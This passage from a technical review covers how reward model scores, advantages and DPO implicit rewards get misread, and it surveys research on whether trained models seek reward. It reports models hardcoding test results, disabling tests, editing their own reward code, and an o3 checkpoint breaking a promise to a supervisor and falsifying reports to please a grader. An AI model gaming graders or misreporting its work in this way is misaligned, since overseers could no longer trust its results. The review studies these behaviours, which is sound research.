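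Poolwise provides a more independent test, in which WildReward's advantage disappeared. The 8-billion-parameter version of WildReward selected HelpSteer responses with an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other models. Its scores may well be comparable across prompts as predictions of user satisfaction without being better measures of what HelpSteer's annotators judged helpful.

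Satisfaction is also a poor basis for a safety threshold, because users often react badly when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 labels that reflected such reactions in a dataset of 186,000. Without this correction, the smaller model's accuracy on pairs where refusing was right was 28.5 percent instead of 90.4 percent.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the single score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The probability of preferring A to B is then the probability that A's rating is higher than B's. The rating probabilities show the model's uncertainty about an answer, but comparisons alone do not determine how high the ratings should be, even on a fixed scale. If the model gives A a 9 and B an 8 with certainty, the predicted preference for A is 100 percent, the same as if it gave them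 a 2 and a 1.

The paper therefore labels some of the data as good, normal or bad and trains the model to keep its ratings in the matching part of the scale. This changed the average benchmark score by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on model size. Even if the method works, the change should be small, because these benchmarks mostly test rankings within prompts. The paper also reports that the distribution of its ratings reflects absolute quality, but it includes no selection test like Poolwise.

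### Calibrating existing scores

Developers who already have a reward model can fit a rule that converts its scores into expected ratings, using a sample of responses that people have rated. If the rule uses only the score and keeps the scores in the same order, the converted scores have a meaning on that sample, but choosing the highest-scoring responses gives exactly the same responses as before.

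To change the selection, the rule needs more information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted

predicted rating = a + b₁(r − m) + b₂m,

where r is the response's score and m is the average score of the prompt's reference responses. If b₁ and b₂ are equal and positive, the rule ranks responses by their original scores. If b₂ is zero, it subtracts the whole prompt average. The data can therefore determine how much weight the prompt average deserves. They fitted the rule on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, where it changed the average rating of the selected responses by between −0.011 and +0.018 points. The best of several more complicated rules gained 0.024, which was also too little to distinguish from zero.

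Thresholds carried over well to similar data but badly to a different dataset. Thresholds that kept 30 percent of the responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35 percent on the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same thresholds kept 46 to 60 percent for five of the six models. In one case, the share of accepted responses with a rating below 2 rose from 0.4 percent to 8.0 percent. The two datasets have different responses and annotators, so changing offsets are only one possible explanation. Whatever the cause, a developer who uses such a threshold to block bad answers could accept more of them on new data, and would discover this only by collecting new ratings from that source.

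## Advantages and log-probability ratios read as rewards

Differences between reward scores can also be misread, even though prompt offsets don't change them. Developers usually treat a function fitted to human preferences as a reward, a measure of what people value at each step. If people were judging the quality of decisions, the function approximates an advantage instead. A similar misreading occurs with direct preference optimization, a widely used method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Researchers compute rewards from the trained model's log-probabilities, but these depend on wording as well as on what people prefer.

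### Two paths with the same total reward

Robots and game-playing agents often learn from people's choices between *segments*, which are short stretches of behaviour. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its destination. The example compares two two-step segments, one in which the agent moves toward the destination and one in which it moves away. The table gives the main quantities for an agent that starts five steps from the destination. Value means value under the best policy, written V*.

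| Quantity | Two steps toward | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of each step | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Total reward in the segment | −2 | −2 |
| Value at the start | −5 | −5 |
| Value at the end | −3 | −7 |
| Return, if the agent acts perfectly afterward | −5 | −9 |
| Advantage of each step | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The total reward within a segment is its *partial return*, which leaves out everything that happens afterward. *Regret* is the return that the agent gives up by not making the best decisions, so it equals the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed. When actions have predictable results, it is also

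regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end)).

For the second path, this gives −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.

Most people would probably prefer the path toward the destination. A logistic preference model gives that path a 50 percent chance of being preferred if it uses partial return, and a 98 percent chance if it uses regret.

### From preferences to a mistaken reward

Knox and colleagues' argument has four premises:

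1. When people compare two segments, the chance that they prefer one depends on the difference between two totals. Each total adds up some function g over the steps of a segment.
2. People judge segments by regret, so g is the optimal advantage, which is the advantage under the best policy.
3. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss. With enough data, the fitted function therefore approximates the g behind the preferences, apart from anything the loss leaves free.
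4. Developers use the fitted function as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Developers therefore train the agent to maximize a sum of approximate advantages while believing it is a sum of rewards. They cannot detect the error from the loss, because its formula is the same whether g is a reward or an advantage. Only the second premise is in dispute, since the others describe the standard method or its assumptions.

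### Why the mistake often does no harm

In every state, the best action has an optimal advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. If an agent receives these advantages as rewards, its total reward is at most 0, and it reaches 0 only by always choosing actions that were optimal in the original task. The exact optimal advantage therefore has the same optimal policies as the true reward. In the example, each step toward the destination now earns 0 and each step away earns −2, so the agent still goes to the destination.

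This is a case of *reward shaping*, which means changing a reward to make learning easier. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that the optimal policies stay the same if the new reward is

r′ = r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s and s′ are the states before and after the action and Φ is any function of the state. (With discounting, γ multiplies Φ(s′).) Along a path, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total changes only by the difference between the endpoints. Choosing V* for Φ turns the reward into the optimal advantage, at least on average over an action's possible results. An agent with this reward doesn't need to plan ahead, since the immediate reward already shows which action is best. The discount factor also stops mattering.

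Treating an advantage function as a reward can appear to improve training. Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in 100 simulated grid worlds, and it learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 simulated preferences than from the true reward. A developer who saw such results would have no reason to suspect that the function was not a reward. But the reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because the agent could just take the action with the highest advantage in each state.

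### When loops gain or lose reward

These guarantees require the highest value in every state to be exactly 0, and a fitted function rarely satisfies this. If all the segments have the same length, adding a constant to every step changes both totals equally, so the loss stays the same. Suppose training adds 1.5 to every advantage in the example. A step toward the destination now earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, and it can earn unlimited reward by repeating this forever and never arriving. Choosing the action with the highest advantage in each state would still take it straight to the destination.

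A negative shift causes the opposite error. Suppose a robot should patrol a building forever, so each patrol step has an advantage of 0, while shutting down has an advantage of −10. If the fitted advantages are 0.1 too low, patrolling earns −0.1 per step and shutting down earns −10.1 once. Without discounting, the robot gets the highest total reward by shutting down immediately.

To test this reasoning, Knox and colleagues fitted functions to simulated regret-based preferences in 90 very small grid worlds. Across 1,080 runs, they varied the number of preferences, the length of the segments and whether there was noise. In each run they compared using the fitted function as a reward with choosing the action with the highest value in each state. The two methods performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, whether the highest-reward loop gained or lost reward correctly predicted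 which method did better. In the remaining two, both methods were close to optimal.

The bias can help by accident, for example when loops gain reward in a task where the agent should never stop. Developers can't count on this, because Knox and colleagues did not find out what determines whether loops gain or lose reward. The share of affected runs is also weak evidence about larger tasks, since these worlds had at most ten cells.

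Their remedy adds steps to training segments in which the agent finishes early. If the agent reaches its destination after one step of a three-step segment, two extra steps in a finished state fill the rest of the segment, each with a reward of 0. Adding 1.5 to every ordinary step then raises the total of this segment by 1.5 and that of an unfinished segment by 4.5. The shift now changes the predicted preferences, so the loss can penalize it. In 30 grid worlds, the extra steps moved the highest value in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Without the extra steps, policies trained with the fitted function as the reward performed poorly.

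A simpler correction is to subtract the highest value in each state from all the values in that state. In the 90 small worlds, this removed every difference between the two methods. Knox and colleagues still advise against it because it can cause harm if people did judge by partial return. In the example, the true reward is −1 for every step, so subtracting the maximum would make every step worth 0 and leave the agent no reason to reach its destination.

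### What a chatbot's reward model may have learned

When developers trained chatbots such as ChatGPT and Sparrow on comparisons between single replies, they treated each reply as a separate task, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. This is hard to justify in a conversation, where each reply affects later ones. Developers also can't infer the right discount factor from these comparisons, because the partial return of a single reply is its immediate reward, whatever the discount factor.

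Knox and colleagues point out that the procedure makes sense if the scores are advantages. An optimal advantage already accounts for the rest of the conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is right whatever the discount factor. Interpreting the scores this way doesn't change how the program runs.

Suppose a user asks for help with a program but doesn't describe the fault. Guessing at a solution has an immediate reward of 2 and leads to a conversation worth 3 more. Asking a clarifying question has an immediate reward of 0 but leads to a conversation worth 8. The totals are 5 and 8, so the question has an advantage of 0 and the guess an advantage of −3. Annotators who think ahead will prefer the question. Someone who reads these advantages as rewards would conclude that people enjoy clarifying questions more than attempted solutions, although the question's immediate reward is 2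 points lower.

The misreading would matter more if developers added up the scores over a whole conversation, because prompt offsets could then reward the chatbot for prolonging the conversation or ending it early. Knox and colleagues did not test this with a language model. The difference largely disappears for single-reply tasks, because nothing follows the reply.

### Do people judge by regret?

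The evidence for the disputed premise comes from a simple delivery game in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). The researchers taught people the game's rules and payoffs, then asked them to compare short routes. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Average Bradley-Terry loss measures how well each model predicted the choices, with lower scores being better. Guessing 50 percent every time scores 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of 54 and 57 percent for the chosen route. Regret therefore predicted choices better but left most of the variation unexplained. The game made the best route hard to find, which put the regret model at a disadvantage because it assumes people can recognize good decisions.

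A separate analysis tested the premise more directly. Among pairs of routes with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the route that improved the agent's position more, which partial return alone cannot explain.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that the way researchers ask for preferences also affects the answers. People in the comparison groups already leaned toward regret. Training people to judge by either partial return or regret, with ten people in each group, moved their choices significantly toward the standard they were taught. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices toward partial return, but asking which path reflected better decision-making did not change them significantly. A function fitted to such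 choices therefore depends partly on the instructions, even if what people want stays the same.

Predictable games also can't show whether people judge decisions or results. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one in 1,000 chance of paying 100. Buying it loses 0.9 on average, so the regret is 0.9 whether the ticket wins or loses. Someone who judged by results would approve of buying a winning ticket, because it leaves the buyer 99 better off. In the delivery game, nothing depends on luck, so judging by regret and judging by results always give the same answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added random events in one experiment, but a question meant to direct people's attention to results instead made them judge significantly more by regret.

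People may also judge an action against the learner's current behaviour rather than the best possible policy. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) argues that trainers' feedback depends on that behaviour, and describes the strategy of praising a good action less as the learner adopts it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that such feedback is better represented as an advantage than as a reward. Someone who read the declining praise as a reward might conclude that the trainer no longer wanted the behaviour.

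People's mistaken beliefs can also enter the data. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models people as judging a segment by its rewards plus the value they expect afterward, so they may prefer a road that they wrongly believe leads home. The paper shows that an algorithm can still infer people's goals if it uses this model. An algorithm that assumes people judge a segment only by the rewards within it (its partial return) would attribute the preference to the road itself.

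### The reward implied by a language model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses to the prompt x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

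The last term is a prompt offset, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. Developers can therefore replace the reward in the loss with the log-probability ratio and train the language model directly. The ratio β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), computed with the trained model π, is called the *implicit reward*.

This derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that both responses answer the same prompt, and that the trained model is the best policy for the reward behind those choices. The last assumption is easy to overlook because every language model is the best policy for the reward defined by its own ratios, so the formula produces a number even when training has failed. That number reflects people's preferences only to the extent that the model fits their choices.

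A response with a high implicit reward can still have a low probability. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the probability of response A from 0.001 to 0.002 while lowering that of B from 0.004 to 0.003. A's implicit reward is 0.069 and B's is −0.029, but the model is still more likely to write B.

The level of the implicit reward does not indicate quality either. Because the trained model's probabilities must add up to 1, the average of exp(implicit reward/β) over the original model's responses is always exactly 1, whether a prompt's responses are all excellent or all terrible. Like requiring logits to sum to zero, this constraint fixes the level without giving any information about how good the options are.

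The meaning changes again for single tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that under the best policy

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s),

where s is the text so far, a is the next token and s′ is the text with that token added. The right side is the reward after shaping with V*, so a token's implicit reward is its optimal advantage for the penalized task. The intermediate values cancel over a complete response, which leaves its total reward minus a constant for the prompt. A single token can score highly just because it makes a good continuation more likely. For example, a "However" that leads to an important correction may have a high score even if nobody values the word itself.

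Token scores can still be useful for locating mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model on preferences between summaries, then inserted two errors, a salary of 250k and a management position, into a summary of a post about a job offer. Both errors stood out in the token scores. They present this as a qualitative observation, and one would expect it of an advantage, because an error makes an otherwise good response worse.

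Implicit rewards often fall during successful training. Suppose the original model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.047 and −0.092. Their average, weighted by the original probabilities, is −0.022. This average starts at 0 and is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers often train the original model on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble what it already writes, and their average implicit reward tends to fall too. A developer who saw this fall might conclude that training was failing, even while the gap between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses was growing.

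### Same data and loss, different reward models

An explicit reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the whole response, while an implicit one uses log-probabilities. Developers can start both from the same language model and train them on the same preferences with the same loss, but *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that the implicit version consistently did worse.

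An implicit reward model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them, so the difficulty of writing them may not explain why it performs poorly. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with an accuracy of 0.993, against 0.980 for the explicit model, but failed to produce a single correct one. This is possible because the reward depends on a ratio of probabilities. If the probability of a correct route rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion, its implicit reward rises by β log 10, but the model still almost never writes it.

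Their own explanation is that a training step affects responses outside the training data differently in explicit and implicit models. In an explicit model, the step raises the score of any response whose internal representation is closer to the preferred response than to the rejected one. These representations capture much of the meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred response usually scores higher too. In an implicit model, the step raises the probability of particular tokens, which lowers the probability of others that could appear in the same place. Making "Yes" more likely as the first word can make "Certainly" less likely, although both express agreement.

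Razin and colleagues proved a version of this for one-token responses and fixed internal representations. In this setting, the implicit model's accuracy stays at chance for tokens it has not seen in training, while the explicit model can generalize if the representations are suitable. They then trained both types of model, without these restrictions, to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both types reached perfect accuracy on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round, with an accuracy of about 0.02.

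Tests on realistic data gave smaller differences and one reversal. The table shows average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
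| Mathematics | Same dataset | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The fifth row is the clearest sign that the implicit models depend on wording. They were almost perfect on their own mathematics dataset but close to chance on another. Yet implicit models trained on chat did better than explicit ones on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this and expect factors besides wording to matter, so the results do not show that explicit reward models are always better.

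### Inspecting a learned function to find out what people want

Suppose an overseer examines the function learned from the delivery game, hoping to find out what its players value. The true rewards are 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep and −1 for an ordinary step. But if the function is an optimal advantage, it assigns 0 to reaching the destination and to every other step on the best route, so the overseer would find no sign that the players wanted to get there.

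The penalties would be misleading too. Five steps from the destination, the best return is 50 − 4 = 46. Hitting a sheep there gives −50, so its advantage is −96. If the delivery were worth 100 instead of 50, the advantage would be −146. An overseer who compared the two advantage functions might conclude that people had come to care more about sheep, when only the value of the delivery had changed.

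Using advantages as rewards can also lead an agent to act wrongly after the environment changes. In the example of the two paths, suppose a barrier now blocks the direct road and the shortest detour takes nine steps. If the old advantages depend only on the state and action, driving at the barrier still earns 0 each time, while the detour earns −4 in total. An agent maximizing them would push against the barrier forever. With the true reward of −1 per step, it would take the detour.

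An overseer who reads an implicit reward as a measure of what people want could make a different mistake and take a preference for certain words as a preference about content. In the experiment with agreement and disagreement, someone who checked the paraphrases would have concluded that people preferred disagreement. Nobody has documented an audit that went wrong in either way, but the errors are easy to miss, since an overseer who tested the implicit models only on the original wording would have found perfect accuracy.

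## Reward read as human utility or as the model's own goal

Developers often describe a reward model's scores as a measure of human values. This treats the score as a *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is to the people judging it. Some researchers argue that a model trained with reward will come to want reward. Others fit utilities to models' choices and interpret them as the models' own values.

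### What a utility requires

The standard conditions come from a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns choices between *lotteries*, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. A person's preferences must satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
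- *Continuity*: if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to them as B.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers A to B still prefers A after both options are mixed with the same chance of C.

If all four hold, there is a function U such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected U. Only its zero point and its unit are arbitrary.

Suppose a chatbot's answer can be excellent, passable or useless, and we assign a utility of 1 to an excellent answer and 0 to a useless one. If a user is indifferent between a guaranteed passable answer and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of an excellent answer and a 20 percent chance of a useless one, the passable answer has a utility of 0.8.

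Ordinary preference data contains no such lotteries. Suppose annotators prefer excellent answers to passable ones 90 percent of the time, and passable answers to useless ones equally often. The Bradley-Terry loss then makes both score gaps log 9, or about 2.2, so the scores could be 4.4, 2.2 and 0. A chatbot whose answers are always passable would average 2.2, while an erratic one whose answers are excellent 60 percent of the time and useless otherwise would average 2.6. But the erratic chatbot has the lower expected utility, 0.6 against 0.8, so a developer who maximized the average score would choose the chatbot that the user likes less.

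### Which axioms preference data violates

Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that training on human feedback relies on this theorem to justify fitting a single score, but that "essentially none" of its conditions hold. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, can be intransitive when the options are complex, and have many dimensions that the score compresses into one.

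A group's preferences can be intransitive even when every member's are consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50 percent preference for every pair, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the annotators are indifferent. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule that meets a few basic fairness criteria avoids all problems of this kind.

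Completeness is harder to check because the interface may force annotators to choose. Anthropic's early interface for comparing answers had eight degrees of preference and no option for a tie. An annotator who could not weigh a kinder answer against a more accurate one still had to pick one, and that choice looked like any other preference in the data.

Drift and framing undermine the assumption behind all four axioms that there is one fixed set of preferences. If annotators favour long answers in one layout and short ones in another, the fitted score reflects a blend that may not match anyone's preferences in either layout.

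Lambert's conclusion is too strong for the continuity and independence axioms. Annotators never choose between lotteries, so their choices can neither violate nor support these axioms. Developers still rely on both axioms when they treat a higher average score as a better result.

A fitted score is therefore better described as a prediction of which answer a particular group of annotators would choose, given their instructions and interface. That is enough for many uses, such as picking the better of two drafts. But the economist Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that choices and preferences differ, and Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1984 that people also have preferences about their preferences. Someone may pick the more flattering answer and wish that flattery did not work on them. Paid annotators also follow written guidelines, so their labels partly reflect what the company asked for. OpenAI's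 instructions for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, devoted pages to ranking answers by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

### What reward models carry besides preferences

Even a perfect set of human choices would not determine everything in a reward model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten leading open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies have about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. All the answers respond to the same prompt, so prompt offsets cannot affect the rankings.

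The rankings differed greatly between models with similar training, even models from the same developer. They also depended on how the prompt was framed. When it asked for the greatest thing, the scores separated positive words more finely than negative ones, and a negative version of the prompt reversed this. The models overvalued common tokens too. Reading a ranking as a record of human values would therefore have led to different conclusions depending on the model.

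References to some identity groups, including "Black people", "Jews" and "homosexuals", received systematically low scores. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be an unintended result of training for harmlessness. One possible mechanism is that abusive texts, which annotators reject, often name these groups, so a network can lower its loss by giving the names themselves lower scores. Inoffensive sentences about the groups would then score lower too.

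A low score for a single word is weaker evidence. In the smallest Gemma-based model, "blacks" scored −9.25, close to "killers" and "massacres", but "pathologist" got the same score, and few people would read that as a judgment on pathologists. Many nouns are bad answers to the question, and the names of groups are especially bad. The low scores for longer references are more troubling, because a chatbot trained on them could learn to avoid mentioning these groups.

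One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigated this difference in the same ten reward models. It used 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst, and lists of words that psychologists had sorted into *agency* (such as "success" and "skills") and *communion* (such as "love" and "friends").

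When the question was about the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The effects were medium-sized. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model.

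The reversal rules out a general preference for certain words. Other results in the study show no such reversal. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, whether the question was about the greatest thing or the worst. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher under both questions. When a reward model favours a word as an answer to opposite questions, its score may just reflect a higher probability for that word.

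Christian and colleagues then looked for the source of the difference. The language models under the reward models showed the same pattern in their token probabilities, both after instruction training and before it, when they had only learned to predict text. To find the words that most distinguish two language models, the team used the score

½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give a token. The difference of logarithms has the same form as an implicit reward. Weighting it by the average probability removes tokens that neither model would write. For example, a token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a large log ratio of 6.9 but a weighted score of almost zero. A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 has a log ratio of only 0.69 but a weighted score of 0.21. In a comparison of small Gemma and Llama models, "Freedom" had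 the highest score of about 85,500 tokens and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families.

To separate the effect of the base model from that of the preference data, the team also trained their own reward models on different base models with identical data and settings. The difference appeared again and was "surprisingly durable" as they varied the source and amount of data. A likely reason is that preference datasets contain few comparisons that bear on whether freedom is better than love, so the loss barely constrains those scores and they depend on what the network learned from predicting text. An overseer who attributed the scores to the annotators would be wrong about their source. However, these are scores for one-word answers, and a chatbot trained on them might not show the same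 difference in ordinary conversation.

### Why reward need not become the goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a model does not necessarily end up pursuing reward just because training favours models that get a lot of it, however capable the model is. The idea that a trained model wants reward usually rests on that inference.

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one of them. In policy gradient methods such as PPO, reward scales the update that makes an action more likely, and the network doesn't have to receive the reward as an input or represent it. Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action.

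Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press updates the robot's parameters, strengthening whatever made it recognize rubbish and pick it up. Later, the robot becomes capable enough to understand that the button changes its parameters. It could press the button itself, but training has strengthened its tendencies to deal with rubbish, not to seek the button. Pressing it might also make the robot stop tidying up, so a robot that cares about tidying has a reason not to press it.

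The selection argument would also support goals other than reward. If the goal in every training task is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for obtaining reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but people mostly pursue other things. Proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward do not support the argument, because they require an agent to try every action, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

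Turner also concludes that reward is a schedule for changing an agent, not a utility function, which ranks outcomes. Reward shaping, described in the previous section, is Turner's main example of researchers already using rewards this way.

The argument shows that reward-seeking does not follow automatically, but it can still happen. If an agent already acts on thoughts about reward, a successful action strengthens those thoughts too. Turner expected reward to be at most a secondary motive, but noted two complications. Training on many kinds of tasks might favour thoughts about reward, because they help on every task, unlike habits specific to one task. Starting from a pretrained language model would also change which thoughts reward can strengthen, and the essay did not analyse how. Both complications apply to today's chatbots.

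By 2025, language models were often cheating on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected test results directly into their code. Many people took this "reward hacking" as evidence against the essay. Turner replied that the term covers both exploiting a badly specified task and valuing the reward signal for its own sake, and that the first does not imply the second. The best evidence on Turner's side is an Anthropic experiment that trained models on increasingly serious ways of gaming their tasks, then gave them access to their own reward code. The models changed that code in well under 1 percent of trials. Turner did concede one mistake. Language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about it can be present early enough for training to strengthen them.

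### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that tries to satisfy its grader and one that tries to do what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They define *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

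The researchers first wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe conflicting preferences. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards Python code with list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list), while users prefer explicit loops. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The documents include both preferences because a model trained only on the grader's might infer that users share it. They never show an AI system acting on the preferences, so the model has no example to imitate. The researchers then trained one copy of a model on each set and compared the code that the copies wrote.

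The team applied this method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, whether the opposing preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The increase was clear in two of the four main task sets and mixed in the other two. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

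A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

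In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. A test in which the model could falsify a report showed a similar change between checkpoints.

The result in the lower right comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. The late checkpoint nearly always left the task unfinished when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, even though the company's leadership supposedly wanted the task done. An honest model would also leave the task unfinished, but it would not break its promise 87 percent of the time when it held the other belief. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early checkpoint, so they probably made honesty more prominent in general. That could explain part of the low figure, but not the much wider gap in the late checkpoint.

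Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four task sets. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained with rewards the models could get by editing test files. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

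The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Still, the experiments provide much better evidence than a model's written reasoning, since reward can appear there for many reasons. Højmark and colleagues also cite some support from Anthropic, which found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

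### Graded tasks and everyday use

Both sides of the 2026 debate over these results accept that models adapt to what they predict a grader will reward when a task looks like a test. They disagree about what this implies for the rest of a model's behaviour.

Sceptics of a general drive for reward point to everyday use. METR, an organization that tests AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. Yet the model gives programmers useful advice on software design, where there is no hidden test and it is hard to say what cheating would mean. If it treated every conversation as an exam, it would waste effort looking for an answer key. Sceptics also argue that many irritating behaviours are fixed habits. A chatbot may keep using a stock phrase that a judge rewarded in training, even after the user explains that it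 has the opposite of its intended effect, whereas a model pursuing approval would stop using it.

Their opponents reply that models also cheat in ordinary programming work, especially during long unsupervised runs, in which some have disabled tests they could not pass. Companies also use detailed rubrics to grade open-ended work such as software design. Good behaviour on such work may therefore be another case of producing what the grader rewards, with a grader that is harder to fool.

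Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. They do not claim that any model pursues reward in every context, which the everyday evidence counts strongly against. Their definition is also broader than Turner's, because it includes models that please the grader only to protect some other goal. Their results weaken Turner's expectation that reward would be a minor motive, at least for models without safety training on tasks that look graded. Reward-seeking still needs separate evidence, because it cannot be inferred from the use of reward in training.

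### Utilities fitted to a model's own choices

Researchers can also set aside the training reward and ask models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked them to choose A or B. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

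They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, which gives each outcome x a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The predicted chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the chance is 76 percent. As with reward model scores, the zero point is arbitrary, so a negative utility does not show that the model considers the outcome bad.

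The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, which is good evidence of transitivity. The evidence for completeness is weaker, because the models had no way to decline a comparison.

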